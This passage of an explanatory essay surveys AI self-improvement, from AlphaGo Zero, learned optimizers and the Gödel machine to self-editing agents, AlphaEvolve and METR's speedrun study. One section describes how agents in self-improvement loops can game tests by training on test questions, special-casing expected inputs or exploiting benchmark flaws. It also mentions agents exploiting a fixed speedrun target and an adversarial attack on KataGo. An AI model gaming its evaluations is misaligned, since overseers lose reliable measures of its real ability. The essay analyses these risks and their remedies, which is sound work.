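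AlphaGo Zero came closest to improving its own training process when its search settings were tuned. Silver and colleagues tuned them with an automatic optimiser, using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again before the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The network from one run was therefore used to improve the training process for the next. But the improvement covered only a few numerical settings, and people decided when to tune them and which ones to adjust.

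Computing power was another fixed input, since the program's improvement at the game did not increase the number of games DeepMind could run at once. The finished program could play on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, but training needed far more. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, a single machine would need about 12 years to play 4.9 million games. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run roughly 1,500 games at once.

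### Other games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same training loop for chess and shogi as well as Go. The main change was dropping the 400-game test between networks and always generating games with the latest version of a single network. That network again started from random weights and learned to predict the moves its own search favored and the results of its games, which could now include draws (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Within 24 hours, AlphaZero was playing chess and shogi at a superhuman level, using 5,000 of DeepMind's chips to generate the games.

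AlphaGo Zero's designers listed everything in their program that was specific to Go, such as the scoring rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating a position doesn't change its value. Someone adapting the method to another game had to replace only the items on this list. Samuel, by contrast, would have needed a new set of evaluation terms for every game.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, needed even less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, while MuZero learned its own model of what each move would lead to and searched with that. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned to play 57 Atari video games. It still needed the real game to supply the results it learned from.

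DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each board game, starting from random weights, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it play shogi or learn shogi faster. A program that was getting better at learning should learn a second game faster for having learned the first. The method became more general between 2017 and 2019 because researchers redesigned it twice.

### Weaknesses that self-play missed

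A win in Go is unambiguous, so the evaluator in self-play is as reliable as it can be for any single game. But it scores only the games the program plays, and these all come from recent versions of the same network. If one version misevaluates a certain kind of position, its opponent probably does too.

AlphaGo Zero showed early hints of this. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training. Silver and colleagues also warned that ratings based on self-play alone are unrealistically high, so they included AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui in their calculations.

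KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains in a similar way and plays at a superhuman level, had a much more serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program did not play Go especially well, but it learned to steer games towards positions that KataGo misjudged, and won more than 97 percent of the time. It let KataGo surround a small group of its own stones, then surrounded the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

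People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The researchers then tested a version of KataGo trained against such attacks and found it was still vulnerable.

KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself without correcting this mistake. Such positions probably came up too rarely for the network to learn much about them. A test against an earlier version would not have revealed the problem either, because neither side would have set the trap. KataGo remains far stronger than any person in ordinary play, but the attacks show that a program can keep improving by its own measure and still have a flaw that an amateur can exploit.

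### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether a single AI system could improve quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". When AlphaGo Zero appeared, they drew opposite conclusions from it.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a post for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. As he understood Hanson's position, progress should depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from different companies. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler. Computer Go had also gone from never beating a professional to far beyond human ability in about two years. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system and that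 AlphaGo is not a general AI. But if progress could be this fast without general intelligence, he saw less reason to expect slow progress with it.

Hanson replied that the debate was about ability across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the most capable broad systems, and that a single narrow system was weak evidence either way.

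Hanson is right that we can learn little about the economy from success at Go, because few fields have an exact simulator that can play out millions of attempts and score each one without error. But he probably gives the result too little weight. AlphaGo Zero replaced several specialised parts of the older programs with one network and played better as a result, which is some evidence against the idea that strong performance needs a lot of hand-built complexity. Large language models have since provided much better evidence, because they handle a very wide range of tasks with a fairly uniform design.

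The two disagreed less about recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that fast progress might not even require it, since people had raised AlphaGo from 3,144 to 5,185 points in two years by improving and simplifying its design. He did not claim that AlphaGo Zero was an example of recursive self-improvement. The rise shows how quickly a well-funded team can improve a program when every idea gets a clear test, but not how quickly the program could have improved itself if it had been able to do the team's work.

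## Systems that learned how to learn

Self-play improved AlphaGo Zero's network but not its training method. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", a program improves the method itself. A better learning method should help with every later task, which might include finding an even better method. Some methods found this way are now in everyday use. But few of these programs have worked on their own improvement process, and those that did relied on a layer that people had designed.

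### Two nested loops

A meta-learning system runs one loop inside another. The inner loop learns a single task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The outer loop measures how well the inner loop learned, changes how it learns, and runs it again, usually on many different tasks.

Most neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. At each step *t*, it adjusts the network's weights φ by the rule

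φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − α∇ℓ(φₜ)

The loss ℓ measures the network's errors, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. People wrote this rule, and people choose α. Adam, a very widely used optimizer, is a more elaborate rule that also adapts the step for each weight. A learned optimizer replaces the rule with a small neural network *U*, which has weights θ of its own:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − *U*(∇ℓ(φₜ), …; θ)

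The outer loop searches for the θ that gives the lowest loss across a collection of tasks. Testing each value of θ requires training a network with it, so a single step of the outer loop can take as much computation as a full run of the inner loop.

The outer loop is itself a learning method, so a third loop could improve it, and a fourth could improve the third. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, stacked loops in this way, using gradient descent to tune the learning rate of gradient descent, and so on upwards. The more levels they stacked, the less the results depended on the settings at the top. But each level only adjusted the numerical settings of the level below, and none could produce a different learning rule.

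### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program with no fixed outer loop at all. It starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and its goal, a formula *u* for expected future reward. While the solver works, the proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program and looks for a proof that

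*u*(switch to the new code now) > *u*(keep the present code)

When the machine finds such a proof, it rewrites its software. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. It can also replace the goal, but only if the machine proves that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that it accounts for the alternative of continuing to search. Keeping the present code means searching further, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of better rewrites the machine might find later. If a rewrite would bring the total reward to 110 but the machine could expect 120 by searching further, it could not prove that switching now is better, so it would keep searching. A change to the proof searcher must pass the same test, which counts its effects on all later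 rewrites, so the machine needs no third or fourth loop.

The theorem assumes that the goal can be written as a formula and that the axioms do not contradict each other. For the rewrites to work in reality, the axioms must also be true. The optimality is relative to the machine's initial axioms and proof searcher, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore rewrites whose benefit it cannot prove, either for this reason or because the proof does not fit within its time and memory. He does not think this matters much, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

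Engineers don't seem to work this way. DeepMind's team switched to residual networks because the program played better Go with them, and nobody could have derived the 600-point Elo gain from axioms. Schmidhuber allows the proofs to use observations and probabilities, so in principle the machine could reason from experiments as engineers do. But it would need axioms that connect the result of a small experiment to performance on future tasks, and for most of machine learning nobody knows how to write them.

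The search is also extremely slow. The initial proof searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving longer ones far less time. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a program of length *n* gets a *K*⁻ⁿ share of the search time, so finding it can take about *K*ⁿ times as long as running it. With 50 instructions and a program 20 instructions long, that factor is about 10³⁴. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 300 million years, even if the program finished in one step. Schmidhuber treats this factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof.

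Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own proof searcher, and that some proofs are easy. For example, it may be simple to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time it takes to install the change. Such proofs could start the process, but they concern the program's speed, not whether it would learn better. No Gödel machine is known to have substantially improved itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a language-model agent from 2025, borrows the name but tests its rewrites on benchmarks instead of proving that they are improvements.

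### Learned optimizers

Working systems relied on measured results instead of proof. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to act as an optimizer. It beat general-purpose, hand-designed optimizers on the tasks it had trained on, and also worked on new tasks with a similar structure. As the title suggests, they trained the network itself by gradient descent, which the new optimizer did not replace in this outer loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts this work among the minor examples of AI partly automating AI research.

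The choice of evaluator mattered. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) reports that when the outer loop rewarded an optimizer only for reducing errors on the training examples, the optimizer reduced them faster than existing methods, but the networks it trained did poorly on new examples. Rewarding it for performance on examples held back from training gave better results.

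The largest attempt was VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues trained at Google (2022). One part of VeLO processes a whole block of weights in the network it is training and sets up a tiny network that adjusts each weight in the block. To improve VeLO, the outer loop made small random changes to its weights, trained other networks to completion with the altered versions, and moved VeLO's weights towards those of the versions that did better. This training ran on up to 4,000 of Google's specialised AI chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 chip-months.

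VeLO trained faster than Adam on all 83 small test tasks, even after Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task. It was more than four times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on 14 percent. On over 85 percent of the tasks, a single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 runs of a strong hand-designed optimizer, each with different settings.

VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those it had trained on. It underperformed on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and on an 8-billion-parameter language model it was unstable and did worse than an untuned, hand-designed optimizer. Its results also worsened in runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned to stand still instead of walking.

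*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), an independent test, was less favourable still. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, left at their default settings, on four larger tasks. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task and was not consistently faster. It also needed tuning, although Metz and colleagues had described it as free of settings. Users must specify how many steps the training will last, and this number could determine whether VeLO reached its training target. Given the full length, VeLO missed the target on predicting advertisement clicks but reached it on a task about molecules, and given three-quarters of the length, these results were reversed.

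Since then, researchers have trained learned optimizers with much less compute. In *Celo* (2025), Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues argue that VeLO's compute requirements made further improvement impractical. They trained their own optimizer in 24 GPU-hours, about 100,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO, though the chips differ. Its successor, *Celo2* (2026), outperformed VeLO on language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

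*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) changed how learned optimizers are trained. Earlier outer loops kept restarting from untrained networks, so they mostly trained the optimizer on the easy first steps. Huang and colleagues saved networks from the point where progress had stopped and often restarted from those. Their optimizer trained for less than seven GPU-hours on 8-by-8-pixel images, yet it beat AdamW, the usual modern form of Adam, on every large task they tried. It also beat Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but lost to it at 1.3 billion.

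This is good transfer from such tiny training tasks, but people supplied much of the knowledge behind it. The best version starts by imitating Muon and includes Muon's central mathematical step, and its outer loop uses AdamW.

### Optimizers that trained optimizers

Several experiments have tested whether a learned optimizer can train other learned optimizers. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes using one to train new optimizers from scratch, and compares this to a compiler that compiles its own source code. But a hand-designed method had trained the first optimizer.

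Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed that starting point:

1. They created ten learned optimizers with random weights. Each trained on a varied set of tasks, and an optimizer picked from the same ten updated its weights.
2. About every three hours, the system compared two of the optimizers on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it.
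3. Half the time, it then picked a new trainer from the population at random. Occasionally it also changed how long each stretch of training lasted.
4. The process ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores.

At first the optimizers learned slowly or not at all, because their trainers were as bad as they were. After several days, some were about as good as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. They were also better trainers, so progress sped up. By the end they outperformed Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

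The optimizers were training themselves, and the gains grew for a time. This is probably the clearest case of such a loop speeding itself up. But the optimizers started from random weights, so much of the acceleration was recovery from an extremely slow start. Metz and colleagues did not compare the population with one trained by Adam, so the experiment doesn't show that self-training was better than the ordinary method. They tested the finished optimizers on the same collection of tasks used for training. People had also designed the procedure by which the ten optimizers competed, and no optimizer could alter it.

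VeLO failed a harder test, even though its training tasks had included some learned optimizers. In small-scale tests, it sometimes matched or beat Adam at training other optimizers. But when Metz and colleagues used it to train a new optimizer with the same design as VeLO, at nearly the original scale, the loss fell at first and then diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO did train an older, simpler design, which kept improving over three days. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach" because training an optimizer was too different from the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

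### Searching for architectures and whole algorithms

Other outer loops changed the design of the network instead of the rule that trains it. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to propose designs for others. The system trained each proposed network from scratch, measured its accuracy, and used the result to improve the next proposals. To find an image classifier, they trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at a time. Later neural architecture search methods cut the computation required by several orders of magnitude, partly by letting candidate networks share weights.

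A 2019 experiment made it unclear how much the search itself was contributing. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same set of options that the search methods used. On standard tests of image recognition and language modelling, random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. When the random designs shared weights, they matched or came close to the best results from architecture search. Most of the improvement had come from the people who chose the options, because they had already narrowed them to sensible designs and a random choice was usually a good one.

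AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, left out most of the human knowledge built into architecture search. It started with empty programs, added and changed elementary mathematical operations, and kept the programs that learned small tasks best. It rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, and later some refinements. Random search did much worse than evolution because hardly any random list of operations can learn anything. The search therefore contributed much more than in architecture search, but it found techniques researchers had known for years, and the evolutionary procedure itself never changed.

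### A reinforcement-learning rule found by machine

A program that learns by reinforcement needs a rule for turning rewards into better behaviour. Humans invented TD-Gammon's rule, which moves each prediction towards the next one. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas.

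Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reported a learned rule that beat the hand-designed ones. The researchers ran a population of game-playing agents in many environments. The rule was a separate network that took each agent's recent experience as input and set targets for what the agent should do and predict next. The outer loop adjusted this network so that agents following it earned more reward. The researchers didn't specify what the agents should predict, but some of the predictions turned out to track upcoming large rewards, and others tracked how varied the agent's future choices would be.

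*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that Disco57, the rule found on Atari games, reached an average of 13.86 over the middle half of its normalised scores, ahead of earlier hand-designed rules. It also worked in games the outer loop had never used, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Disco103, a second rule trained on more varied environments, did better still.

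This is stronger evidence of transfer than VeLO's results, since the rule worked in unfamiliar games and improved with more variety in training. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future. But Disco103 was better because people gave the outer loop more to learn from, not because Disco57 helped to find it. The score in a game is also a clear measure of success that is easy to compute. Researchers have rarely compared different ways of learning these rules, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, so it is hard to say which part of the method matters most.

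### Why the gains did not compound

Each outer loop could change only what its designers had made changeable. VeLO could learn a new way to adjust weights but could not propose a new architecture, and architecture search had the opposite limitation. Lenat ran into the same problem with EURISKO, which kept needing new kinds of slot. Systems in which a language model edits code, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, can search a much larger space.

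A larger search space is useful only if the outer loop has enough computing power to explore it. The 2021 experiment with ten optimizers used about 13,700 core-years of computing in ten days. To save time, researchers train on small tasks, but the result then has to transfer to large ones. AlphaGo Zero didn't need this transfer because it trained on the game it was going to play.

Transfer can also fail in ways that are hard to predict. *Learn2Hop* (2021) tested learned optimizers that look for stable arrangements of atoms. Optimizers trained on a simple model of the forces between atoms transferred well to silicon, where they beat standard methods, but those trained on silicon did very badly on the simple model. For a self-improvement loop to continue, a learned optimizer must transfer to the task of training its own successor, which VeLO failed to do.

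Even with perfect transfer, there is a limit to what an optimizer can add. Suppose one made all training four times faster, the speedup VeLO achieved on many of its test tasks, and could also run its own outer loop. The next optimizer might then arrive in a quarter of the time. For the gains to keep pace, the second optimizer would have to make training four times faster again, and so would the third, which would bring training down to 1/64 of the original time. An optimizer can't add information to the training data or make the network larger, so there is less to gain each time.

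On some tasks, a better optimizer can already add little. In the advertising test by Rezk and colleagues, the final loss on new examples ranged from 0.1237 for the best of the six optimizers to 0.1305 for the worst. On a medical imaging task, the gap was under 2 percent. The differences were larger on image recognition, so the choice of optimizer still matters, but continued improvements to the optimizer would not keep improving AI indefinitely.

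### What entered ordinary use

Some discoveries did become standard parts of neural networks. In 2017, Google researchers searched for activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies between its layers. They found one, Swish, that raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points in two existing networks. Many large language models now use a layer based on Swish, but other researchers had already worked out the same formula by hand.

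Architecture search had a larger effect on image recognition. It produced the base network for EfficientNet, which Google introduced in 2019. Researchers then worked out how to scale the network up, and the largest version slightly beat the best existing model of its type and was 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster. Both the search and the scaling method contributed to this gain.

In 2023, another Google team used evolutionary search to find a program that people then simplified into Lion, an optimizer only a few lines long. Lion cut the computing needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, but on language models it performed about as well as Adam or somewhat better. These savings were valuable and made later AI research a little cheaper, but none of these components went on to find its own replacement.

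Developers still train most models with hand-designed methods. Lu, Kuba and colleagues, who used meta-learning to discover a reinforcement-learning rule in 2022, later observed that developers were still training leading language models with PPO, a hand-designed algorithm that was then six years old. Hand-designed optimizers were also still the dominant choice in practice in July 2026, according to Huang and colleagues, whose own learned optimizer beats AdamW.

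## Language-model agents that change their own code, data and training

A language model can change much more of an AI system than a learned optimizer can, because it can write code, and the system's tools, training data and training scripts are all text. Most recent work uses agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, running commands and reading the results until they finish the task. Agents have rewritten the software around themselves, sped up the code that trains new models, and trained smaller models from start to finish.

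### What the systems change

Chen and colleagues divide most of the papers in their survey into four groups.

| What improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | 393 | An agent rewrites its own tools while its model stays the same |
| The trained model | 340 | A model trains on problems and answers that it wrote |
| The evaluator | 318 | A model learns to judge answers more accurately |
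| The research process | 139 | An agent looks for faster ways to train models |

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

In the simplest systems, a model criticises its own answer and writes a better one. The improvement disappears when the conversation ends, and it may be small without outside information. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55 percent, and the later rounds mostly reworded the earlier ones. A single check against outside evidence in the third round led the models to make larger changes again.

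Other systems store what they learn. Many agents, for example, keep a library of "skills", written procedures that they can load when a task needs them. Agents are still poor at writing these procedures. On the SkillsBench benchmark, procedures written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by language models made no measurable difference.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

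Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that rewrites its own scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. It works like this:

1. An archive starts with one simple agent. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files.
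2. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of being picked, and each working child it already has lowers it. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature. It then receives this proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. A child that solves over 40 percent of these and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140 tasks.
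5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent. A separate run on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

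The changes were ordinary good practice. The agent began to view files by line numbers and to replace a short string instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. EURISKO's random changes to long rules usually broke them, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of working code and can write a page of code that runs.

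Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, and the full system outperformed both. In one, the original agent did all the editing. The agents it produced became better programmers but never did the editing themselves, and scores rose in the early rounds but soon flattened. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad edit could hold back every later round.

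The first comparison, which Lenat never made, suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents, as a recursive loop requires. The evidence isn't conclusive. A full run cost about $22,000 and each reduced version about $10,000, so extra computing may explain some of the difference.

A run took two weeks, or roughly eight hours for each new agent with two in progress at a time. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a later run with newer models at about $13,000 and reports that most of it went on testing. A faster programmer would do little to shorten a loop like this, because the tests would still take most of the budget.

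The language model, the benchmark, the archive and the rule for picking parents all stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a system could one day rewrite its own training script, but say that this would take too much computing power for now. They leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

The loop could not improve its underlying model, but replacing the model by hand gives some idea of what a better one would add. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved only 19 percent of the tasks, while the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. So the scaffold did more than compensate for quirks of the old model, and it became more valuable with a better model. But that model came from Anthropic, not from the loop. An agent can probably add only so many useful tools and working habits before the ability of a fixed model becomes the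 limit.

Later systems have changed some of the parts that earlier ones kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, because an agent that programs well may still produce weak ones. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making changes can itself be edited in a system called Hyperagents. Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later results of 56.7 and 78.3 percent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, but these systems used different models, so it's hard to say how much of the rise came from better self-editing.

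### Training on self-made data

A system needs training data to change its model's weights. In the basic method, a model tries many problems, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, trains on them and repeats the process. People must supply the problems. In Absolute Zero, a method that a team led by Tsinghua University introduced in 2025, the model also writes the problems.

The problems are puzzles about short Python programs. Each has three parts: a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees some of this and has to work out the rest. It might predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Training goes as follows:

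1. The model proposes a program and an input, with a few earlier puzzles as examples. At the very start, the only example can be a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash or give a different answer each time, and records the output of the rest.
3. The same model tries to solve the puzzle several times, and the interpreter checks each answer.
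4. The model earns a reward of 1 for each correct solution. For proposing the puzzle, it earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded, or nothing if every attempt failed.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded proposals and solutions more likely.

If the model solves a puzzle in two of eight attempts, proposing that puzzle earns a reward of 0.75. Proposing a puzzle that it solves every time, or one that is impossible, earns nothing. The best puzzles to propose are therefore those the model can only just solve. As the model improves, old puzzles stop earning a reward and it has to find harder ones. In AlphaGo Zero, an opponent of equal strength had the same effect.

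Absolute Zero reports that its model did better on coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The gains in mathematics are more interesting because the model trained only on puzzles about programs. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new ability or brings out ability that the model had already picked up from human writing. If it mostly does the latter, the gains will end once all of that ability has been brought out.

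Such loops often stop improving. A model that proposes its own problems can settle on a narrow band that reliably earns rewards, which leaves it little to learn. A study of self-play cited by Chen and colleagues found that collapse is the default unless the system controls which data enters training and ties its rewards to something real. Even a reliable reward may not prevent collapse. In one series of experiments on code, the reward came from a real test of correctness, but the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt still rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero.

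A different problem, called model collapse, appears when models train on earlier models' output without any check. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original data describes a rare disease. A model that produces a limited sample of text may include too few of these sentences, or none, and the next model learns even less about the disease. Over several generations, the unusual cases disappear. Mixing in real data slows or prevents this. Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely closed loop degrades but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has worked out how much outside information a system needs to avoid degrading.

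Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that self-improvement by current models consistently levels off, partly because the models have limited access to their own workings. A model can't inspect its weights and predict what a change to them would do. But AlphaGo Zero couldn't either, and it improved for 40 days. The lack of a reliable evaluator outside Go seems a better explanation for most of these plateaus.

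### Better evaluators, and scores that mislead

Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators because these never accept a false proof. Tests and benchmarks come next, followed by models trained as judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. The less reliable evaluators cover more kinds of work. For example, a model can score an essay, which a proof checker can't do. The strongest examples of self-improvement use evaluators near the top of the ranking.

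Some systems try to improve the evaluator as well as the agent. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, agents and their evaluators change together, so the test doesn't become too easy as the agents improve. But the new evaluator also needs checking. When one model both writes the answers and judges them, it tends to make the same mistakes in both roles. Training then rewards the errors the model is most confident about, which makes the model more confident in them.

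An agent can also raise its score without improving. It might train on the test questions, write code that works only for the cases it expects, or keep a version that scored well by luck. This doesn't require intent to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will find such shortcuts if they exist and are easier to find than real improvements.

In ordinary software, a false gain in a test score wastes some effort. It does more harm in a self-improvement loop, because the winning agent makes the next round of changes. Suppose an agent produces two new versions of itself. One is better at programming and scores one point higher. The other is no better, but scores three points higher by exploiting a flaw in the test. The loop keeps the second, so an agent no more able than the last one makes the next round of changes. If this happens every round, the score keeps rising without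 the agents becoming more able. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the higher score also gives the second version more descendants, which inherit the exploit.

The usual remedy is a test that the agent can't see or alter. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that AIDE², a research agent that rewrites itself, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Lenat's protected code served a similar purpose in EURISKO. A hidden test works only if it measures the right thing, and in all these systems people still decide what that is.

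### AlphaEvolve and the one-percent saving

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves programs that a computer can score. People provide a starting program and a scoring function. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring function tests them, and a database stores the best programs as examples for later proposals. Google applied AlphaEvolve to the computing behind Gemini, so its results fed back into AI development.

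DeepMind reported several gains from AlphaEvolve. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. It also made a kernel, a small program that runs one basic operation on a chip, 23 percent faster. Gemini's training uses this kernel to multiply matrices, and the change cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve made another kernel up to 32.5 percent faster and simplified an arithmetic circuit that went into the design of a future Google chip.

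AlphaEvolve is a clear example of AI output feeding back into AI development. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output "compounding into AI development", but "compounding" is too strong. If a training run takes 100 days, the faster kernel AlphaEvolve found saves one day. Another saving of that size would require a new discovery, and the extra day does very little to help produce one.

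If AlphaEvolve's discoveries grew in proportion to the available computing, which is a generous assumption, a 1 percent saving in computing would raise the next saving from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. The extra gain would be only a hundredth the size of the first saving. In the formula for a loop that dies out, *r* is therefore 0.01, and the total gain due to the first saving is 1/(1 − 0.01), or about 1.01 percent. Any further gain would come from running new searches, which would have found nearly as much without the first saving.

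Speeding up the same kernel further would also save little training time. A 23 percent speedup that saves 1 percent of training time implies that the kernel took up only around 5 percent of it, so even a kernel that ran instantly would save no more than that.

A hundred separate 1 percent reductions would still cut training time by 63 percent. But the loop would compound only if each saving made the next one noticeably easier to find. The effect might be larger if faster training produced a Gemini that was much better at proposing edits, but 1 percent more training is far too little for that.

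### What agents added to the NanoGPT speedrun

AlphaEvolve's results don't show how much it contributed compared with human researchers. METR (2026) made such a comparison in July, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The chips and the required accuracy are fixed, but contestants may change almost anything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Humans did almost all the work, though an AI system produced at least one record.

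The contest is small, but some of its ideas have spread well beyond it. In an earlier note on the records, METR (2026) lists Muon among the ideas that started there. Muon is the optimizer that still beat a learned rival on larger language models.

METR estimated the cost of the human work by interviewing two of the most active contributors and having a language model estimate the hours behind each record. The early records took little work because contestants mostly borrowed known techniques. After about the nineteenth, each 1 percent speedup took roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. That amount stayed surprisingly steady while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contributors said they had become more skilled while good ideas had become rarer, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. All of these figures are very uncertain, partly because they leave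 out much of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips and run for five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. At the human rate of improvement per dollar, $10,000 would have produced a speedup of about 4 percent.

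The agents did better with small budgets. METR measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. Below that amount, the agent is better value. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human work on the speedrun. These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could find each 1 percent improvement for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

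The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' ideas and thought about 70 percent were good enough to include. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. Some changes only exploited the fixed target error, such as freezing part of the network once its error was within about 0.001 of the target. These shortened the measured time but would be little use for training any other model.

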